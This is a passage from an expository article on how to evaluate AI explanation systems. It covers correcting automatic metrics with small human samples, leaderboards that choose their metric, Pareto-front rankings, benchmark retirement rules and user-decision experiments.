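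None of the explanation studies described here has followed a leaderboard in this way. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a specialist seminar where speakers noted that many explainability studies involve no human evaluation and that replications are rare. One participant had found that 160 publications proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. A repeated study would therefore also have to ask raters the same questions each time.

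### Correcting scores with a small human sample

Organisers can also use human ratings to correct each system's score directly. Suppose a system writes 1,000 explanations, and a program gives them an average score of 0.80. People rate a random 100 of them on the same scale, and their average is 0.66. The program's average for those 100 is 0.78, which is 0.12 higher than the human average. The corrected estimate for the system is 0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68.

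If the team then finds a trick that adds 0.10 to every automatic score without improving the explanations, the program's two averages rise to 0.90 and 0.88. The measured error rises to 0.22, so the estimate stays at 0.68. The method therefore protects against metric overfitting, as long as people rate a new sample for every system.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, studied a more general form:

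estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (automatic average on everything - automatic average on the sample)

The example uses λ = 1. If λ is 0, the formula does not use the automatic scores. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the automatic score is poor, and a better score makes it more precise. Statisticians have since developed this approach under the name prediction-powered inference.

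The saving depends on two quantities. One is ρ, the correlation between automatic scores and average human judgements of single outputs. The other is γ, the variance caused by disagreement between judges, divided by the real variance between outputs. Compared with using human judgements alone, the correction reduces the number of judgements required by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 - ρ² + γ)

With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, the factor is 1.14, so the evaluation needs about 12% fewer judgements. Even a perfect automatic score would only halve the number needed, because the judges would still disagree with each other.

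Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and found that the correction reduced costs by only 7 to 13%. They also asked people to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating its overall quality. This lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36 but raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. Editing therefore costs more overall, even though it needs about a third fewer judgements for the same precision relative to the real variation between summaries.

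Trusting the automatic score instead can be worse. Chaganty and colleagues cite an analysis of a summarisation competition in which teams optimised their systems for ROUGE until the systems scored as high as human-written summaries, but hardly improved in human evaluations.

Newer tests confirm that the correction works, but the share of human ratings it saves depends on the metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied it to differences between translation systems in six WMT datasets. When unrated texts far outnumber rated ones, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% and one of 0.6 saves about 36%.

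Gao and colleagues also checked 95% confidence intervals. Intervals calculated from GEMBA alone, a metric that uses a language model as a judge, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, they did so close to 95% of the time. The standard significance test can still give too many false positives when there are few human ratings. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable in simulations but detected fewer real differences.

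*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to explanations. In one of its datasets, AttributedQA, 19 systems each answer the same 1,000 questions and cite evidence. People had judged whether the evidence supports each answer. The researchers revealed only 250 of these judgements per system and measured how well different methods recovered the result from the full set.

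A simple method achieved most of the reduction in error. It sorts a system's answers into ten groups by automatic score, has people judge the same share of each group, and averages the judgements, weighting each group by its size. For most systems, choosing answers to judge without using these groups made the average squared error 1.5 to 3 times as large. Adding even the best fixed linear correction to this method reduced the error by only another 1 to 5%.

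More elaborate methods sometimes made the estimates worse. One gave fewer human judgements to groups where the automatic scores looked certain. This halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. The method had cut the number of judgements from 25 to 5 in the second system's highest-scoring group, where the automatic scores were almost 1 but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Liu and colleagues also found that a method with a smaller error for each system can be worse at identifying the best system, so organisers need to test a method on the ranking they intend to publish.

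*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human and automatic ratings such a study needs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to leaderboards that choose each comparison based on earlier votes, which most versions do not allow.

Corrections that assume the source of an error without checking it are riskier. Language-model judges often favour long answers, so researchers may subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on a set of summaries in which the longer ones did tend to be better. The correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Current judges also disagree with people too often to replace them. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences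 between two chatbot answers 68% of the time.

A correction also cannot make up for what human ratings miss, such as faithfulness.

### Letting human ratings choose the metric

*Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) proposes leaderboards that accept metrics as well as systems. The leaderboard ranks metrics by how well their scores for single outputs correlate with human ratings, then uses the best metric to rank the systems. If a new metric or new ratings change which metric is best, the leaderboard switches to that metric. It saves all outputs, so it can rescore old systems with the new metric.

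This remedy addresses researchers' habit of relying on old metrics. Kasai and colleagues found that 68% of machine-translation papers at two major conferences in 2021 relied on BLEU alone, although better metrics existed. Among translations from Chinese that people rated equally, BLEU scored machine translations 0.62 standard deviations higher than human ones, compared with 0.27 for COMET. A leaderboard that keeps such a metric penalises systems for producing translations more like those people write.

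The leaderboards also combine three metrics into a weighted sum. To imitate the arrival of a new system, the researchers fitted the weights without one system's ratings, tested them on that system, and repeated this for every system. The table shows correlations with human ratings.

| Task | Best single metric | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, Chinese to English | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Translation, English to German | 0.49 | 0.51 |
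| News summaries | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Image captions | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The combination failed on summaries mainly because of one unusual system, a version of GPT-2 that was not trained on the standard data. Without that system, the combination beat the best single metric. A leaderboard that adjusts its metric automatically can therefore become worse when a new kind of system is added.

Collecting good human ratings is the main expense. Kasai and colleagues used experts with detailed scoring rules, because crowdworkers often overrated fluent but inaccurate text. When the two groups disagreed strongly, two people checked the ratings and mostly sided with the experts, but one of them was the paper's first author.

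The published results describe the leaderboards in January 2022, so they do not show whether changing the metric keeps a ranking valid over years of competition. Picking the best of 15 metrics also favours metrics that happened to suit the rated sample. Once teams know the new metric, they can start to optimise for it, so the method still depends on regular new ratings.

### Ranking systems on several scores

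Schuff and colleagues' leaderboard with several unaveraged scores is meant to make it less worthwhile for teams to chase a single number. It uses Pareto fronts. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Removing the first front and repeating the procedure gives the second front, and so on. Here are five invented systems:

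| System | Fact-F1 | Usability | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 1 |
| C | 75 | 90 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 3 |

B beats D on both scores, and D beats E on both. None of A, B and C beats another on both, so they share first place. The method doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of fact-F1 are worth one point of usability.

Schuff and colleagues applied this to the 15 systems in their HotpotQA study, using six human measures: usability, mental effort, utility, consistency, correctness and completion time. The systems fell into only three fronts, and eight shared first place. One of the eight was the synthetic system that gives random answers with the reference sentences. It is worse than the reference system on usability, utility, consistency and correctness, so only completion time or mental effort can have kept it in first place.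 This may be because people quickly recognise a wrong answer when they see good evidence.

Adding measures to a ranking puts more systems in first place, because each measure gives a system another chance to beat its rivals on something. If 15 systems had purely random scores on unrelated measures, the first front, meaning the systems that no other system beats on every measure, would contain on average 3.3 systems with two measures, 9.1 with four and 12.8 with six. Schuff and colleagues recommend adding measures only when there are enough systems. Organisers could also set minimum standards, such as a required level of correctness, which would have excluded the random answers.

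When ranked by automatic scores instead of human ratings, the same 15 systems formed seven fronts, with the reference system alone on the first. But the system that pairs reference answers with random sentences was on the third front, ahead of S2G-large and Text-CAN, although it came last in the human ratings. A ranking with more fronts is therefore not necessarily more valid.

Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that a team can reach the first Pareto front by optimising only one score. They place more value on a system that beats the whole existing front, which is harder to do by optimising one score. Related scores can rise together, as translation metrics do, so several overlap scores would offer less protection than scores that measure different things. Nobody appears to have tested whether teams on such a leaderboard build better explanations.

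### New questions, retirement rules and margins of error

Replacing test questions protects against test-set overfitting, but not against metric overfitting. It also protects against contamination if the new questions stay hidden. Limiting what teams learn from each submission, as the Ladder does, can slow overfitting between replacements.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly, for example by rotating hidden subsets of questions or collecting questions that current models get wrong. They also want organisers to publish confidence intervals and the spread of the leading scores, and to set criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark when they design it. Their advice is based on a survey of existing benchmarks, not a trial of these measures. LiveBench's high saturation index suggests that new questions alone do not keep the leading models' scores distinguishable.

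New questions can differ in difficulty, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. The best way to address this is to run old systems on the new questions. HotpotQA's distractor setting would allow this in principle because teams submit their code, although someone would have to keep the old software working. Keeping the same annotation rules and reusing some questions would help show whether a change in scores comes from the systems or the annotators.

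Organisers could adopt a simple retirement rule, such as ending the rankings once the first and fifth systems have been statistically indistinguishable for two years, while keeping the benchmark as a basic check. The two-year wait matters because a technical advance can end a plateau, as it did on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores only after an audit had found many faulty problems. A rule set in advance could have triggered such an audit earlier.

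Publishing margins of error takes almost no effort and stops readers from treating tiny gains as progress. Making the margins smaller takes much more work because it requires more test questions. HotpotQA would need between about 34,000 and 111,000 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in joint-F1, depending on how much scores vary from question to question. It would need fewer if the two systems tend to fail on the same questions. The larger figure is close to the size of the entire dataset, including its training questions. Half a point of joint-F1 may also be too small for any reader to notice, so collecting more questions could take a lot of work without helping anyone choose an explanation.

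### Judging explanations by users' decisions

A more fundamental change is to measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing how well programmers fix their code after receiving an explanation. It describes tests on real tasks as matching people's needs most closely, but also as the most expensive.

Jessica Hullman's calculation with an ideal decision-maker can also help researchers interpret such tests. Suppose a question-answering system is right 60% of the time, and users must accept or reject each answer:

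| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who knows only that 60% of answers are right | 60% |
| People who see the answer and the documents | 85% |
| People who also see an explanation | 88% |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees the answer and the documents | 95% |

The details of each case can raise accuracy by up to 35 points, from 60% to 95%, so the task is suitable for testing explanations. People already get 85% right without an explanation, which leaves at most 10 points to gain. A randomised experiment then measures the actual benefit, which here is 3 points. Without the 35-point and 10-point figures, researchers could not tell whether 3 points is a poor result or nearly the best possible.

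An explanation computed only from the documents and the answer gives the ideal decision-maker no new information, so its value comes from helping real people notice what they would otherwise miss. Hullman's method therefore still needs an experiment with people, even after the calculations show room for improvement.

Such experiments have to be large. Detecting a rise from 85% to 88% with 80% power takes about 2,000 independent decisions per group. If each participant makes 25 decisions, each system needs 80 people, compared with five in the HotpotQA study. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person are correlated.

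The results may also fail to distinguish between explanation systems. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with an average error of 10.0 years. Seeing a model's prediction reduced the error to 8.4 years, but adding an explanation did not reduce it further. The quality of the explanation also made little difference, so rankings based on this task would mostly reflect chance.

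Researchers often use a simpler substitute, such as asking people to predict what a model will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an AI agent's next action much more accurately after reading the new method's explanations than with no explanation. The study found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those of human experts.

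In a prediction task, if the model is usually right, people can predict its answer by working out the right answer themselves, without learning anything about the model. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) therefore adds deliberately poor models, whose answers differ from what people would expect.

Success on a substitute task may not carry over to real decisions. Schuff and colleagues cite 2020 work by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that results from simplified tasks can contradict results from real ones. Asking users which explanation they prefer can also mislead, because in that work the decision aid people rated higher was not the one that helped them most. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it, since people who overestimate their understanding may rely on the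 system too much.

It is still useful to measure both whether people like an explanation and whether it improves their decisions, because they may not use a helpful explanation they dislike. Neither measurement shows that the explanation is faithful. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system with random highlights would do well in a decision test. If users need to know how a model reached its answer, perhaps to repair the model, researchers also have to test faithfulness, preferably on models whose mechanism they know.
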